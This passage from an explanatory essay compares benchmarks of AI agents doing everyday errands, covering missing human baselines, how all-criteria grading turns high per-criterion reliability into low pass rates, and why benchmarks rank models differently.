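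A more useful study would compare each errand's result in simulation with its result in real use. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 errands in simulation. In supervised real use, it succeeds on 45 of those 60 and on 10 of the 40 it failed. Its chance of real success would be 75% on an errand it had passed in simulation and 25% on one it had failed. Someone could use those figures to decide whether to hand over an errand. For errands that end with a request to a live site, researchers could collect the figures by blocking that request, as *ClawBench* does, but the pharmacy errand would need a real brother to take part.

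There seems to be no published success rate for ordinary people on a simulated-life benchmark, which leaves agents' scores without a human baseline. *ClawBench* has a human reference run for every task, which shows that someone could complete it at the time. But the annotators chose which tasks to keep and had to finish each one, so the reference runs don't show how often a typical person would succeed on a first attempt. The human checks in *EverydayBench* cover the judge, not the tasks.

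Without a human baseline, a score of 62.5% on *ShellBench* is hard to interpret. If careful people pass 95% of the tasks, the best agents are far from being good assistants. If people pass 60%, perhaps because they also forget to name one of five source files, the agents are doing well and the rubric is stricter than everyday life requires. A fair comparison would give people the same request, records and time, and would include people who don't know the household, since an agent also starts without a family member's knowledge.

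### How 80.6%, 62.5% and zero can all be true

OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 has results on several of these tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | 80.6% | Average reward over repeated attempts at 169 tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Score on tasks that involve operating a computer |
| *ShellBench* | 62.5% | Single attempts that met every criterion |
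| *ShellBench*, three attempts | 48.8% | Tasks passed all three times |
| *EverydayBench* | 49.4% | Tasks with at least 85% overall and no weak part |

On *HandsOffBench*, meanwhile, no combination of model and harness completed any of the 32 projects. A single level of reliability can produce a similar spread. Suppose an agent meets each criterion with probability 0.943, independently of the others. With partial credit, it scores 94.3%. If a task has eight criteria, about the average on *ShellBench*, and the agent has to meet them all, it passes

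$$0.943^8 \approx 62.5\%$$

of the time. A *HandsOffBench* project has 195 criteria on average, and the chance of meeting all of those is

$$0.943^{195} \approx 0.00001,$$

or about one in 90,000. To complete half of such projects, the agent would have to meet about 99.6% of the criteria.

Real failures cluster, so actual scores fall less steeply than this. The tests differ in more than length. OpenAI ran LifeVal at a very high reasoning setting, whereas the *ShellBench* figure averages three settings and five harnesses. The 80.6% may also include partial credit. Each score measures something different, and none is the true rate of everyday competence. An average that includes partial credit is weak evidence that an agent can handle a month of errands without supervision.

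Tests with similar names can differ in how they rank models, as well as in the scores they give. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. One social bias test produced a ranking closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. The study used only single-turn tests, so it suggests that agent benchmarks may have the same problem but does not show that they do. For example, two benchmarks of everyday tasks that both grade written reports might agree because they reward thorough reports, whatever else they measure.

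The few available comparisons between everyday benchmarks are reason to take the warning seriously. Astra ranked first of twelve on *ShellBench* and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked ninth, but Sonnet passed 37 of the 77 *EverydayBench* tasks, only one fewer than Astra. Sonnet ran at high effort on *EverydayBench*, which explains part of the difference, since its *ShellBench* rank also rises at high effort.

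Recent progress also looks larger on some tests than on others. On LifeVal, Astra is only 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.9 points and takes about half the time per task. On *EverydayBench*, Astra leads by 6.5 points, or five tasks, which could be luck. LifeVal may have little room left to show improvement, or Astra may have improved mainly at things that LifeVal doesn't test.

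GPT-5.4 has the widest gap between scores, with 73.0% on LifeVal and 6.5% on *ClawBench*, although LifeVal and *ClawBench* both describe their tasks as everyday ones. On *ClawBench* it often quit after a few steps while running in a harness that OpenAI hadn't designed, on websites that tried to block it.
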